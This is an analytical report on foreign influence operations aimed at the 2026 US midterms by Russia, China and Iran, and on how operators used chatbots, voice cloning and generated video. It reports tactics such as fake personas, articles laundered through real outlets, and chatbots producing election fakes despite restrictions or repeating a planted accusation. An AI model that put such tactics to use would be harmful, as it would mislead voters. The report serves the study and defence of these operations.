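News coverage of the 2026 clips came quickly. The Insider published the original Russian version of its report, *Бот-сеть «Матрёшка» начала кампанию по вмешательству в выборы в Конгресс* (2026), on 12 September, when the 16 clips were at most two days old. MS NOW had covered them by the same date. On 24 September, Lead Stories' *FAKE New York Times Videos Of Alyssa Milano, Rachael Harris, Sean Astin* (2026) checked more celebrity clips, this time under the New York Times's name. European news organisations also reported on the campaign, including the Austrian agency APA in *Verfälschte Kurzvideos kursieren vor US-Midterms* (2026) and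 the Lithuanian news site Diena.lt in *JAV rinkimai tapo Rusijos dezinformacijos kampanijos taikiniu* (2026).

The most popular posts had only dozens of interactions when this coverage began, so most people who heard of the campaign probably learned of it from the news. In that sense, the press gave the clips a wider audience. But the e-mails and tags probably didn't prompt the coverage, because MS NOW and The Insider both got the story from Bot Blocker, which had been watching the network's accounts.

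These readers also came across the clips very differently from people scrolling through X. Lead Stories began its headline with "fake", and The Insider refused to link to the posts to avoid spreading them. However, The Insider's headline quoted the clips' ugliest insult, so someone who saw only that headline would have learned both that the campaign was Russian and what it was meant to make people think about Democrats.

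Within days, the operators also used the attention to circulate fake clips in which Brandy Zadrozny, the MS NOW reporter who had exposed the campaign, appeared to retract her reporting. Shalev (2026), in *Russian Operatives Clone Sarah Jessica Parker to Stop Democrats Voting*, inferred that the operators expected to be exposed and had decided it did not matter.

Greenfield argued from the same reporting that posts with only dozens of interactions could hardly tip an election, and that the story was an attempt by Democrats to revive old accusations about Russia. He was right that the clips had drawn little response, and readers could judge this for themselves from early reports that gave the interaction figures. Reports that gave only the view counts would have repeated numbers that bots had produced.

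## What did China, Iran and other states do?

China and Iran also tried to influence Americans in 2026, but researchers found much less activity from either country than from Russia. According to Drozdiak's *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation* (2026), a Bloomberg article, people familiar with US intelligence described Russia in mid-October as the most aggressive of the three and knew of no evidence that any foreign actor was targeting voting infrastructure. Politicians and companies accused China of much more than anyone had observed.

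### China's fake American voters

The clearest Chinese activity around the midterms came from Spamouflage, a long-running network of fake accounts that researchers link to China. On 30 October, four days before the vote, Graphika reported that accounts probably belonging to the network were posing as American voters on X. Some posts questioned the integrity of elections and the legitimacy of American democracy, according to ABC News' *Graphika finds China-linked Spamouflage accounts posing as US voters on X* (2026).

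Graphika described only a handful of accounts. One attacked Democratic leaders during the October 2025 government shutdown and also criticised immigration policy. Four others promoted personas styled as supporters of Trump's MAGA movement. Another, with more than 200,000 followers, presented itself as a blog about Philippine culture while posting pro-China and divisive American material. Graphika could not tell whether someone had hijacked this account or its owner had sold it. Its followers had presumably come for the Philippine culture, so their number is a poor measure of its American audience.

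This mixture doesn't amount to support for either party. Observers have long thought that China mainly wants to weaken confidence in American elections, and *What the U.S. Can Learn from Taiwan About China's AI-Powered Election Meddling* (Lee, 2026) reports a similar view among researchers who study Chinese campaigns in Taiwan. Linvill saw "no chance" that Spamouflage would sway any real political conversation, because it imitates Americans so badly. He considers it more effective at harassing Chinese people abroad whose views Beijing dislikes.

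A rare measurement of such networks comes from the 2022 midterms. DiResta recalls in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again* that Twitter gave researchers the posts of six networks it had removed, three connected to China and three to Iran. Of their 705,864 tweets, 592,333 (84 percent) received no likes, though one tweet drew 31,303 engagements.

Chinese activity was even harder to find on Facebook and Instagram. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), which mainly covers the first half of the year, includes no case study of a Chinese network. But Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) ranks China among the top three sources of foreign influence networks, along with Russia and Iran.

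One of Drozdiak's sources alleged that China-backed efforts had targeted specific races relevant to US policy on China. The source named no race, and no example has become public. The allegation is plausible because it fits China's past behaviour. According to Lindsay's article for the Council on Foreign Relations, China typically concentrates on candidates in lower-level races who have criticised its government. In October 2024, US intelligence officials also described Chinese and Cuban interest in congressional races but would not say which ones (The Washington Times, 2024).

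The Chinese embassy denied all of this. Its spokesperson Liu Chang said that China "has never and will never interfere in the U.S. elections".

### Why some researchers worried about WeChat and DeepSeek

In *How China Might Target US Midterms* (2026), published the day before the vote by the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a think tank in Washington, Cook wrote that no research showed Chinese propaganda playing a pivotal role. CEPA's summary of the article called Chinese influence campaigns "not visible". That was slightly out of date, because Graphika's findings had come out on 30 October, a day after an earlier version of the article, *PRC Media Influence and U.S. Midterms* (Cook, 2026). However, a few unconvincing accounts on X don't change the main conclusion.

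Cook was more concerned about places few people had examined. WeChat, a Chinese messaging app, has an estimated 1.5 million users in the United States, and researchers have documented Chinese state censorship on it. A 2025 University of Texas study drew on interviews with 20 Chinese Americans in Texas about political misinformation on the app. One said that, months before Boston's mayoral election, her father had read that an Asian American woman had won it. Another was reluctant to correct older relatives in a group chat. These interviews don't show that Beijing starts such rumours, though they can show how a rumour passes through families.

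The worry about DeepSeek, a Chinese AI model, is more indirect. About a fifth of Americans planned to use AI tools to learn about candidates or decide how to vote. Most would use American chatbots, but American developers increasingly build products on Chinese models, whose answers reflect Beijing's positions on Chinese politics and human rights. However, when a European research group asked five American and two Chinese models 20 polling-style questions about the midterms, the Chinese models' answers did not differ sharply from the others. Any slant might be more likely to appear in answers about Taiwan or a particular critic of Beijing than in a choice between the parties.

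Cook thought Beijing would care less about control of Congress than about removing known critics. Several of these critics were in competitive races, including Senator Dan Sullivan of Alaska, who chaired a congressional commission on human rights in China, and Sherrod Brown, a former member of the commission. Sullivan lost, but the national trend ran strongly against Republicans, so his defeat is not evidence of Chinese involvement.

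### The dispute over data centres

The most prominent accusation against China in 2026 concerned public opposition to data centres, not a candidate. Data centres house the computers that run AI systems. In early August, 61 percent of Americans opposed new data centres in their area, up 12 points from February and March, according to a University of Pennsylvania survey cited in TNW's *X said Chinese bots fuelled the data centre backlash. A researcher checked*.

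In May the Bitcoin Policy Institute, which mainly advocates for the cryptocurrency industry, alleged that Chinese state media, foreign billionaires and Chinese-backed American leftists were working together to stop data-centre construction. It offered little direct evidence, and several of the groups it named denied any Chinese funding or involvement, according to Michigan Public's *The theory taking the rich by storm* (2026). Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* (2026) describes similar accusations from pro-AI groups, which believed they were seeing a barrage of bot messages. Kevin O'Leary, the investor behind the Stratos data-centre project, also blamed China, Deseret News (2026) reported.

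OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), published in June, provided better evidence. OpenAI had banned a group of ChatGPT accounts whose users probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. They wrote their requests in Chinese and asked for English comments and cartoons about data centres driving up household electricity bills. Fake American accounts then posted these on X beside links to genuine news stories. OpenAI found little or no engagement with most of the posts and placed the activity in the lowest category of a scale measuring how far an operation spreads.

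On 27 August, X announced that it had identified about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts, of which 200 had posted about AI and energy policy. X did not disclose how many people had seen the posts or what the other accounts were doing. Linvill searched an archive of suspended accounts for a hashtag visible in X's screenshots. He found 90 posts, all from January, and at least 59 accounts with no engagement. Some of the posts had already appeared in OpenAI's report. X's announcement showed 3.2 million views, so it probably reached far more people than the campaign did.

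Samuel Woolley, who studies propaganda at the University of Pittsburgh, pointed out that the reports he had seen on the subject all came from technology companies with a "vested interest" in building data centres. This is a good reason to check their work, but Linvill's independent search supports the finding that the accounts existed, though not the much larger claim that China created the opposition. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, accepted that China was trying to influence the debate but said he had restricted construction because of complaints from Texans.

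Gong and Hu (2026) defended China in the newspaper Science and Technology Daily. They wrote in *Americans' Opposition to Data Centers Has Nothing to Do with China* that none of the accusers had provided any evidence. That was a fair criticism of the Bitcoin Policy Institute but not of OpenAI, which had published screenshots and described how the operators worked. The connection with the midterms is weak because the posts Linvill found were ten months old by election day and nobody has shown that they promoted or attacked a candidate.

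### Trump's address on China and the 2020 election

In his televised address on 16 July, Trump accused China of carrying out the largest known compromise of election data and US intelligence officials of hiding it. His main evidence, the 220 million voter files, consisted of names, addresses, phone numbers and party preferences, most of which anyone can obtain. FactCheck.org's *FactChecking Trump’s Election Security Speech* (2026) cites a 2020 federal survey in which 30 states and Washington, DC, had essentially no restrictions on who could buy their files. Eleven states charged nothing, while Alabama charged $37,000.

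One document the White House released with the speech describes a Chinese actor downloading state voter information from commercial American websites in early 2022. It says the data could "in theory" help an influence operation, but that the motive was unknown. A partly redacted intelligence assessment, public since October 2022, had already described Chinese intelligence officials analysing several states' voter registrations to study American public opinion.

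Trump said China had bought, stolen or hacked the data. Lindsay says China acquired it legally, which may be too definite, since it is unclear whether the redacted assessment explained how China got the files. But even theft of voter records would not prove the interference that the speech implied, as PBS points out. David Becker, who directs the nonpartisan Center for Election Innovation & Research, explained that changing a voter's registration would require details missing from these files, such as a driver's licence number. Altering large numbers of records would also have caused obvious trouble at polling places, and nobody reported any.

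Trump relied on the one dissenting intelligence officer's view of China's conduct in 2020 rather than the majority's. John Solomon, an adviser to Trump, told reporters after the speech that the intelligence agencies had "zero evidence" of a foreign power changing a vote in 2020, 2022 or 2024. Trump did not publicly raise the matter when President Xi Jinping visited Washington in September.

### Iran's activity during the war

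On 11 March, less than two weeks into the war, Meta announced that it had removed an Iran-linked Instagram network whose operators posed as journalists, commentators and ordinary people. The Record reported that they befriended American users before introducing political messages, and that they gave each invented character several AI-generated profile photographs. Building such relationships takes time, so the work had probably begun before the war.

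In August Meta described another Iranian network, with four Facebook accounts and 31 on Instagram. Its operators claimed to be activists, students and graphic designers in cities such as Atlanta and San Diego, and used American and Canadian internet addresses to hide their location. About 79,400 accounts followed at least one of the Instagram profiles, but Meta did not say how many were real people or Americans. The posts, some of them AI-generated, included anti-Republican messages and material on immigration and the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. The operators also tagged journalists and politicians and proposed collaborations. The advocacy group Combat Antisemitism Movement, citing what Meta had told Axios, reported that none accepted.

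Meta did not name the AI tools behind these accounts. Anthropic has reported Iranian attempts to use its Claude models to build networks of fake profiles and news sites. In October, OpenAI reported that Iranian operators had used AI to polish articles and write comments, mostly about the war but sometimes about US politics. About a dozen online news outlets around the world published their work. Through these outlets, the operators could reach people who would never have followed a fake account, although it is unknown how many people read the work.

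Some of this material could have affected opinion of the Republicans in an election year, but Meta did not report posts about a particular midterm race, and the articles OpenAI described were mostly about the war. One of Drozdiak's intelligence sources said Iran had tried to undermine faith in the electoral system as a whole. The Arab Gulf States Institute's *Iran’s Election Interference Campaigns Against Israel and the United States* reached a similar conclusion about Iran's aims after the vote. Bloomberg could not reach Iran's mission to the United Nations for comment.

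In October, The Yeshiva World's *Iran Reportedly Targeted Israeli Elections With Cyber Operations, Sets Sights on U.S. Midterms* relayed an article in Britain's Telegraph that said Iranian officials had reportedly acknowledged recruiting operatives and forming teams able to break into election-related systems. That would be preparation for election interference, but there is no public evidence that such a team attacked an American system in 2026. Iran does have a record of hacking political campaigns, and US prosecutors charged three Iranian agents over the 2024 breach of Trump's campaign.

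US intelligence agencies also warned that Iran might step up attacks to prolong the war and weaken Trump before the midterms, according to Ajel News' *US intelligence* (2026), which summarised a New York Times report. Such attacks would use military force, rather than an influence operation, to try to affect American politics.

### Covert networks from other countries

No covert operation by any other government against the 2026 midterms is well documented. Meta removed two networks from elsewhere that targeted Americans, among others, but attributed neither to a government. One was a commercial operation run from Israel, probably for several clients, that used AI to write comments in bulk. Its only reported activity in an American election was a small group of bots aimed at New York City's mayoral campaign. The other, linked to a Ukrainian living in Bulgaria, promoted support for Ukraine's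 military and attacked politicians it considered pro-Russian. Its Instagram accounts had about 500 followers.

Lobbying and political spending by citizens are separate from foreign influence operations. Foreign governments may lawfully hire lobbyists in Washington, who generally must register and disclose the work, and American citizens may spend money on candidates because of their views on Israel, Ukraine or Taiwan.

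### Restraint or poor visibility?

China had reasons to hold back. According to the intelligence assessment quoted by PolitiFact, Beijing believed in 2020 that both American parties opposed China, and it expected difficulties whoever won. The same reasoning would apply to a midterm election. *U.S. Intelligence Warns of Russian Disinformation Campaign Targeting 2026 Midterm Elections* (Torres, 2026) summarises a New York Times report in which analysts thought that fear of reprisals might also deter China. Being caught interfering would have been especially awkward with Xi due in Washington six weeks before the vote.

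Fear of reprisals is a less convincing explanation for Iran, which was already at war with the United States. Iran may have had little to gain from a larger online campaign, because the war was hurting the Republicans anyway. This is conjecture, as no Iranian planning documents are public.

Researchers may also have missed something. Finding nothing is stronger evidence when the search was more likely to succeed. As an illustration, if researchers had a 90 percent chance of finding a particular kind of operation, finding nothing would cut the odds that it existed to a tenth of what they were before. With a 20 percent chance, the odds would fall by only a fifth. A large, clumsy operation on X is clearly easier to find than rumours in private WeChat groups or secret payments to a political campaign.

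Researchers are also more likely to find operators who repeat themselves. Graphika recognised several of the Spamouflage accounts by their history, which would not have worked with new accounts run by people who wrote convincing American English. Outside researchers no longer receive the kind of data Twitter released in 2022, and the government had also become less forthcoming. Its annual threat assessment in March left out foreign threats to elections, according to Nextgov's *Annual intelligence assessment doesn’t address foreign threats to US elections* (2026). Official findings can also be slow to appear, as with those on China's part in the 2022 midterms, which came out only in 2023.

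## What did AI change in these operations?

In the cases OpenAI described in 2026, AI did much of the drafting and paperwork, but people still ran the operations and had to find an audience. Outside researchers usually see only what an operation publishes. Companies that sell AI tools can also see some of the work behind it, because operators type requests, drafts and even staff reports into the companies' chatbots. Tisler's September review was based on these companies' threat reports.

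This drafting once took a lot of labour. At its height during the 2016 election, Russia's Internet Research Agency had 400 people publishing almost 1,000 items a week, including blogs, memes and comments, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*. One person with a chatbot could now draft that many short comments in a day.

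### What OpenAI found

Between June and October 2026, OpenAI described five groups of ChatGPT accounts that it had banned for covert influence work. It published its findings on two Chinese groups in June, a Russian group in August (*Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia*), and another Russian group and an Iranian one in October (*Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*).

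| Operation | Probable origin | Main uses of ChatGPT | Reach (1 to 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Bandwagon | Chinese company with provincial governments as clients | Comments, cartoons, code for handling accounts, work reports | 1 |
| Tech and Tariffs | China, possibly linked to the police | Comments and cartoons about US tariffs and technology policy | 1 |
| International Burke Institute | Russia | Posts promoting a supposed think tank, logos | Low 3 |
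| Dark Clark | Russia | Reports to superiors, some fake material | 5 |
| Bogus Bylines | Iran, possibly a firm working for hire | Articles, pitches to editors, comments | 4 |

The ratings come from the Breakout Scale, which measures how far an operation spreads, not whether it changes anyone's mind. A category 1 operation stays on one platform and shows no sign of reaching people beyond its own accounts. Few of the campaigns OpenAI tracks rate above category 1 or 2, according to *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026).

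Of the two highest-rated operations, Dark Clark worked on Latin America and the Iranian group wrote mostly about the war, so neither was mainly about the midterms. None of the five cases covers the Storm-1516 or Matryoshka videos, so the most detailed evidence about AI comes from operations that American voters were less likely to see.

OpenAI also sees only what people do with its own models. OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (2025) reports that Russian operators used other companies' tools to generate videos and had ChatGPT write prompts apparently meant for those tools. Chinese "cyber special operations" emphasise Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers without an account that a company could ban. The operators OpenAI caught may therefore have been the less careful ones.

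### Planning and research on the audience

Chatbots helped operators think about how to attract audiences, but there is little sign that their audiences grew as a result. The Chinese group that posted about data centres had ChatGPT draft and polish work reports. One report analysed how Facebook's groups, hashtags, advertising and recommendations could help build a following, and proposed using believable everyday personas and repeatedly testing topics and formats. The group's posts still drew hardly any response.

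ChatGPT was less helpful with surveillance. A user in the Tech and Tariffs group asked it to design a system to monitor online opinion and collect "harmful" posts by particular people. It gave about 500 words of general advice on storing and managing data, but no ideas for collecting it. OpenAI also mentioned an earlier case in which someone associated with Chinese law enforcement had tried to use ChatGPT to plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister.

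A chatbot can suggest which complaints are common among Americans. It's much harder for it to supply a following that trusts the person complaining.

### Writing and translation

AI has saved the most work in writing, especially in a foreign language. Awkward English used to be one of the easier ways to spot a Russian account. The operators who promoted the International Burke Institute wrote their requests in Russian, asked mostly for English comments, and told ChatGPT to remove any linguistic clues to their origin.

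Good AI translation helps an influence operation only if the operators use it everywhere. This operation also published text produced without ChatGPT, which contained the kind of mistakes the operators were trying to avoid. An article on the institute's website called Germany's former governing parties "the Svetofor coalition", apparently because a translation program had failed to translate the Russian word for "traffic light", the coalition's usual nickname. An associated Telegram channel, which posed as an American outlet, promised "a totally unhackneyed perspective on hazzy".

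AI helped the Iranian group more. Its operators invented seven journalists, used ChatGPT to help pitch articles in their names, and placed almost 100 articles. Linvill told NPR that the language seemed authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish, and that an Iranian operation would have struggled to produce such language a few years earlier.

NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) cites an NBC News finding that the Middle East Monitor, a British-based site, had published at least 21 articles by four of the invented authors. But one persona posted in the community section of Daily Kos, a progressive American site, where anyone can publish without prior review by staff. Johnson noted that the stories often drew few comments or reactions on social media.

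### A propaganda site before and after AI

These cases show what operators asked for, but not how much more they produced as a result. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett, Linvill and Warren, 2025) measured this at DC Weekly, a Russian operation's website that posed as an American news outlet. The site helped launder more than a dozen invented stories, mostly about corruption in Ukraine. Members of Congress repeated one of them, about luxury purchases by Ukraine's president.

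Most of the site's articles were filler to make it look like a working newsroom. Until September 2023, its operators copied them almost word for word, largely from The Gateway Pundit, a hyperpartisan American site, and Russia's RT. From 20 September they used OpenAI's GPT-3 to rewrite stories, mainly from Fox News and Russian state media. The researchers could date the change because the copying stopped and one of the first new articles included a notice that GPT-3 had generated it. Other articles contained AI-generated notes about the instructions used, such as to favour Republicans and Trump. The operators also used AI to score stories for importance, presumably to help choose which ones to run.

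The researchers analysed 22,889 articles published between April and November 2023. After switching to AI, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in its busier period before the switch. They compared against that period because output had dropped in the two months just before the switch, and including those months would have exaggerated the increase.

The subjects changed too. Software divided the text into 28 topics and calculated an entropy for each article:

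H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the article that belongs to topic i. H is zero when an article has a single topic and rises as the article divides more evenly among several. The average H rose about 55 percent, from 0.29 to 0.45. Wack and colleagues took this as evidence that the site covered a wider range of subjects, although strictly speaking the average measures how much individual articles mix topics. They also scored how strongly articles dealt with particular subjects. Between June and October, the average score rose from 0.29 to 0.69 for guns and from 0.61 to 0.83 for crime. Both increases remained after the researchers allowed for coverage of Ukraine and Israel.

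To find out whether quality had suffered, the researchers surveyed 880 American adults, using ten articles about the war in Ukraine from before the switch and ten from after it. Participants rated how much they agreed with an article's main claim and how credible they found the website. The method largely followed *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024). Articles from both periods raised agreement substantially above the baseline. The older ones were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant. The credibility ratings differed by 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1 (P = 0.513).

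The older articles were copied from human writers, so the AI versions roughly matched existing partisan journalism and state propaganda. The operators could now adjust each story's slant and publish more stories without an obvious loss of quality.

The study doesn't show that AI caused the whole change, because the operators changed their sources at the same time and may also have changed their staff or budget. It also has no readership figures. Survey participants read articles that researchers gave them, so their responses don't show how many people found the articles on their own. Publishing 2.4 times as many articles doesn't mean reaching 2.4 times as many readers. GPT-3 is far weaker than the models of 2026, so the text would probably be better today, but the operators would still have to attract readers.

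### Voices, faces and whole scenes

Voice cloning takes the least work of the main ways to fake a video. The software has learned from many recordings how voices differ. It identifies the features that make a person's voice recognisable, such as pitch, accent and rhythm, from a sample of their speech, then reads a new script in that voice. The operator still needs pictures, but these can come from real footage, as in Matryoshka's celebrity clips and the fake newscast about Brown.

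To make a face swap, someone first has to film an actor. Software then replaces the actor's face in every frame with another person's face, at the same angle, with the same expression and similar lighting. The body and gestures remain the actor's, so the operation still has to write a scene and hire someone to perform it.

Fully generated video can be made without an actor or a camera. A model trained on many videos starts with random visual noise and gradually turns it into frames that match a written description or a photograph. It processes the frames together so that a person looks the same throughout. This takes less work than filming but gives the operator less control over what happens in the scene. Fully generated video can be hard to tell from a face swap, as in the Talarico case.

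Much of this technology is free. RSN's *A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools* linked free tools to a "content explosion" by Matryoshka. Ahmed's (2026) *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* described tests by the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, in which popular chatbots still produced fake election images in October despite restrictions.

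Audio fakes can also work. Dark Clark's operators released a clip in which Ukraine's consul in Ecuador appeared to insult Ecuadorians. During protests in Bolivia in May, they released another in which a supposed water company employee said the government was about to cut off the supply to La Paz. Audio alone gives listeners less to check, and residents had an urgent reason to care about their water. The Bolivian government publicly denied the claim, which indicates that officials took the rumour seriously but doesn't show how many people believed it.

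### False personas and the people behind them

AI makes it easy to invent a person. Dark Clark takes its name from Mia Clark, an AI-made persona who supposedly led a Latin American think tank called the Social Research Center. The Chinese data-centre group also asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage interactions across platforms. It used ChatGPT for clerical tasks too, such as extracting usernames and formatting links for spreadsheets.

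Dark Clark, the operation that OpenAI judged to have spread furthest, employed people. Its operators discussed pay scales and decisions about hiring and firing in their reports. Researchers in Latin America interviewed experts and wrote most of the think tank's original material, apparently without knowing that they worked for Russians. Russia's Internet Research Agency had recruited unwitting writers for a fake news outlet in much the same way in 2020. In an article about the midterms, Gordon claimed that Russia no longer needs troll factories because most of its bots are AI chatbots programmed with Kremlin narratives. That may be true of accounts that post simple replies, but it doesn't fit Dark Clark.

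The International Burke Institute used a simpler method to look respectable. OpenAI checked 36 of its articles and found that 34 had been copied from elsewhere, some under the wrong author's name. The site also listed famous scholars as its experts. Fortune (2026) contacted one listed author who had not known the site was using her name, and found that others had died before the institute existed. The institute rejected the claim that it was not a legitimate think tank. A few real people in Israel may have represented it at conferences, but OpenAI could not establish how they were connected to the operators in Russia. The institute's social media posts usually got few views, although its associated Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each.

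AI has also lowered the cost of entry enough for many more firms to sell influence services, according to C. Shawn Eib, head of investigations at Alethea, in Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025). The 2026 cases are consistent with this, since OpenAI thought the Iranian group and the Chinese data-centre group were both probably contractors.

### Reporting the results

Dark Clark's operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports for their superiors. They also generated fake material with AI, but this was a smaller part of the work. Linvill described them as underlings looking for a shortcut and said that "it helped get them caught".

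According to NPR, OpenAI found that the operators exaggerated in some of the reports, taking credit for events they did not cause. This makes it more plausible that Matryoshka's operators inflated view counts to impress officials in Russia, although the evidence comes from a different operation.

One of the boasts was at least partly true. The operators said they had impersonated an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement killed Poles and Jews during the Second World War. A Peruvian outlet reported that one such event had taken place. After a Polish news report about it, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested an entry ban for people who professed support for Bandera. OpenAI considered the campaign the widest-reaching it had found because of this reaction. The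 deception depended on a school trusting what looked like an official request, which was possible long before chatbots.

### False stories in chatbot answers

A false story can get into a chatbot's answers through the model's training text or through web pages the chatbot looks up when somebody asks a question. Training takes months, while a search can find a new page within hours of its publication.

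NewsGuard tested several chatbots the morning after the first Talarico videos appeared. When asked about the fabricated accusation, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot repeated it as if it were genuine. Google's AI Overview, the summary shown above search results, did the same and cited pages that did not mention the accusation. Jessica Brandt described the test in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. The accusation probably reached the chatbots through live search, because nobody had time to train a new model on it. Google and Microsoft, which had both announced safeguards for the midterms in September, did not respond to NewsGuard.

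Brandt attributes the failure to a data void, a subject on which little reliable information exists yet. A false accusation can fill the gap until journalists have investigated it. Search engines have had this problem for years, but a chatbot can turn a few doubtful pages into a paragraph that sounds certain. It's unclear whether Storm-1516 was trying to reach chatbots or benefited by chance when they found its story.

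Chatbots did better with older falsehoods. Between February and August, the Brennan Center tested six of them, including Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek, on claims about rigged voting machines and mass voter fraud. Ahmed reported that they consistently disputed the claims. This fits Brandt's explanation, since reporters and officials have been answering those claims for years. But most of the chatbots could not recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had generated the material themselves. Someone checking a suspicious new clip would therefore have got little help from either a chatbot's search results or its analysis of the clip.

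Brandt argued that chatbots could take Russian content to a much broader audience than any social media post. The NewsGuard test doesn't establish that, because it covered one story on one morning and didn't measure how many users asked about it. Survey evidence suggests the audience was small in 2026. Only 8 percent of American adults reported using a chatbot for information about the election, according to a Pew survey cited in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026). That is well below the fifth who had planned to use AI tools this way, although the two surveys may have asked somewhat different questions. The 8 percent may leave out people who read an AI Overview during an ordinary search and did not think of it as a chatbot.

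Most political questions to chatbots ask for simple facts, such as the date of the election. An audit tested chatbots on when, where and how to vote, and who is eligible. Most were accurate about 92 to 95 percent of the time, but they did worse in Spanish. Their errors could mislead more voters than a planted story does, even with no foreign government involved.

### Quantity, quality or distribution?

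AI has increased the quantity of propaganda. Besides the growth at DC Weekly, Microsoft counted over 200 cases in July 2025 in which foreign adversaries had made fake online material with AI. That was more than twice as many as a year earlier and over ten times the 2023 figure (AP, 2025). Some of the increase may reflect better detection, and the count doesn't measure how many people saw the fakes. Graphika's *Cheap Tricks* found that some AI-enabled operations relied mainly on mass-produced, low-quality material that got minimal engagement.

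AI has changed quality unevenly. It has clearly improved writing in a foreign language and made it possible to put a real person's face or voice into a staged scene. But propagandists use it for more than convincing deception. Daepp and colleagues (2025) interviewed fact-checkers, journalists and officials in Taiwan, and people in India who make or combat such material. The researchers concluded that deception was neither the main reason for using AI nor the main source of its impact, and that the word "deepfake" had given defenders a distorted idea of what to expect.

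AI has changed distribution least. None of the first five cases OpenAI published, in 2024, scored above 2 for impact, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024). Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, said at the time that AI increased volume and improved translation but did not put the results in front of people in a credible way, LAist reported.

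The higher scores of October 2026 mostly support his argument. OpenAI found that campaigns that placed stories in established news outlets appeared to reach more people than those that relied on fake social media accounts. AI improved the Iranians' distribution by helping them write articles that such outlets would accept, but the outlets already had the readers. In the midterms, Storm-1516 likewise depended on its influencers' existing followings.

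## What evidence is there that votes did or did not change?

The evidence about votes is indirect. Democrats won all three Senate races in which fabricated videos had attacked their candidates in late October, so the videos are very unlikely to have decided any of them. They may still have changed several thousand votes, a few hundred or none. No public evidence shows that a foreign government altered ballots or counts.

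### Early verdicts

In an analysis published on 12 November, nine days after the election, CNA said that AI ads and foreign meddling "did not seem to sway" the elections. Experts told CNA that the real harm may have been deeper divisions and weaker trust. CNA's cautious wording was appropriate because a study of individual voters takes much longer than nine days. By then, most of the results were in and specialists could comment on them.

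The claim also covers both AI ads and foreign influence operations. The ads came mainly from American campaigns and political groups, which paid to promote them, while the foreign operations hid their origin and relied on influencers and bots. If one had little effect, that wouldn't show that the other also had little effect.

NPR's late-November article, *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026), was less cautious. It reported Republican strategists' view that campaigns were still learning how to use AI in ads and had much left to try. These strategists were looking back on heavy losses, which might have been worse without the ads, and their opinion is weak evidence of how individual voters responded.

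US campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the midterms, and 90 percent of the ads came from groups affiliated with the Republicans, according to Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026). Deck put this at more than 3,000 times the amount in 2024, which implies that campaigns spent less than about $63,000 on such ads that year. That figure is so low that some of the growth may reflect better identification of AI-made ads. The Republicans used the ads most and lost, but they were also defending an unpopular president and an unpopular war, so their defeat doesn't show that the ads failed.

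### Statements about the voting itself

Election interference would leave different evidence from an influence operation. Investigators would look for signs of interference in ballots, machine records and audits, but the best-known statements after 3 November were political.

President Trump told The New York Times that he was "absolutely willing" to accept the results and to work with the new Democratic majorities. Vice President JD Vance also signalled, less directly, that he accepted them. Their party had lost, so both had a strong motive to publicise any evidence of tampering. Trump later shared posts on Truth Social that suggested the elections had not been "honest" and cast doubt on voting machines. Neither his acceptance nor his later doubts are a technical finding.

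Open Measures, which makes tools for tracking harmful content online, monitored social media in the weeks around the election. According to its 24 November review, *After the Vote*, thousands of accounts spread reports of power cuts and machine errors at polling places on election day. Those accounts speculated that somebody had caused the problems deliberately to stop Republicans from voting. That night, many of them called the vote totals statistically implausible.

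The rumours faded considerably after Trump said he would accept the results. His later posts excited some commentators and activists, but Open Measures did not see the claims spread more widely online or bring people onto the streets. The researchers were tracking posts and possible unrest, so their findings are useful evidence about the reaction to the election but provide little evidence about how people voted.

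The review also covers what federal officials did before the vote. They brought unsuccessful lawsuits over ballot counting, charged people with registering illegally, sent a record number of election monitors and offered a $1 million reward for reports of voter fraud. None of this appeared to affect the results significantly. This finding concerns only the actions of American officials, not foreign operations.

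Federal agencies said less about Russia. Shalev (2026), in the newsletter article *Putin's Fakes Hit Talarico*, looked for a statement by the Director of National Intelligence, the FBI or the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency naming Russia as the source of the videos, and had found none by the night before the election. A full intelligence assessment may be slow to appear and, like the earlier ones, is unlikely to estimate any effect on votes.

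### Results in the targeted races

In Texas, Talarico beat the state's Republican attorney general, Ken Paxton, by almost 1.2 million votes. He was the first Democrat to win a Senate seat there since 1988 (Cobler, *Talarico flips Texas Senate seat in historic Democratic breakthrough*, 2026). Sherrod Brown won in Ohio by about 250,000 votes. The table compares these two results with the Texas races for attorney general and lieutenant governor.

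| Race | Democrat | Republican | Margin | Margin in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas, Senate | Talarico: 5,447,080 | Paxton: 4,250,704 | 1,196,376 | 12.1 |
| Texas, attorney general | Johnson: 5,135,525 | Middleton: 4,503,855 | 631,670 | 6.4 |
| Texas, lieutenant governor | Goodwin: 5,085,428 | Patrick: 4,486,096 | 599,332 | 6.1 |
| Ohio, Senate | Brown: 2,354,302 | Husted: 2,104,029 | 250,273 | 5.3 |

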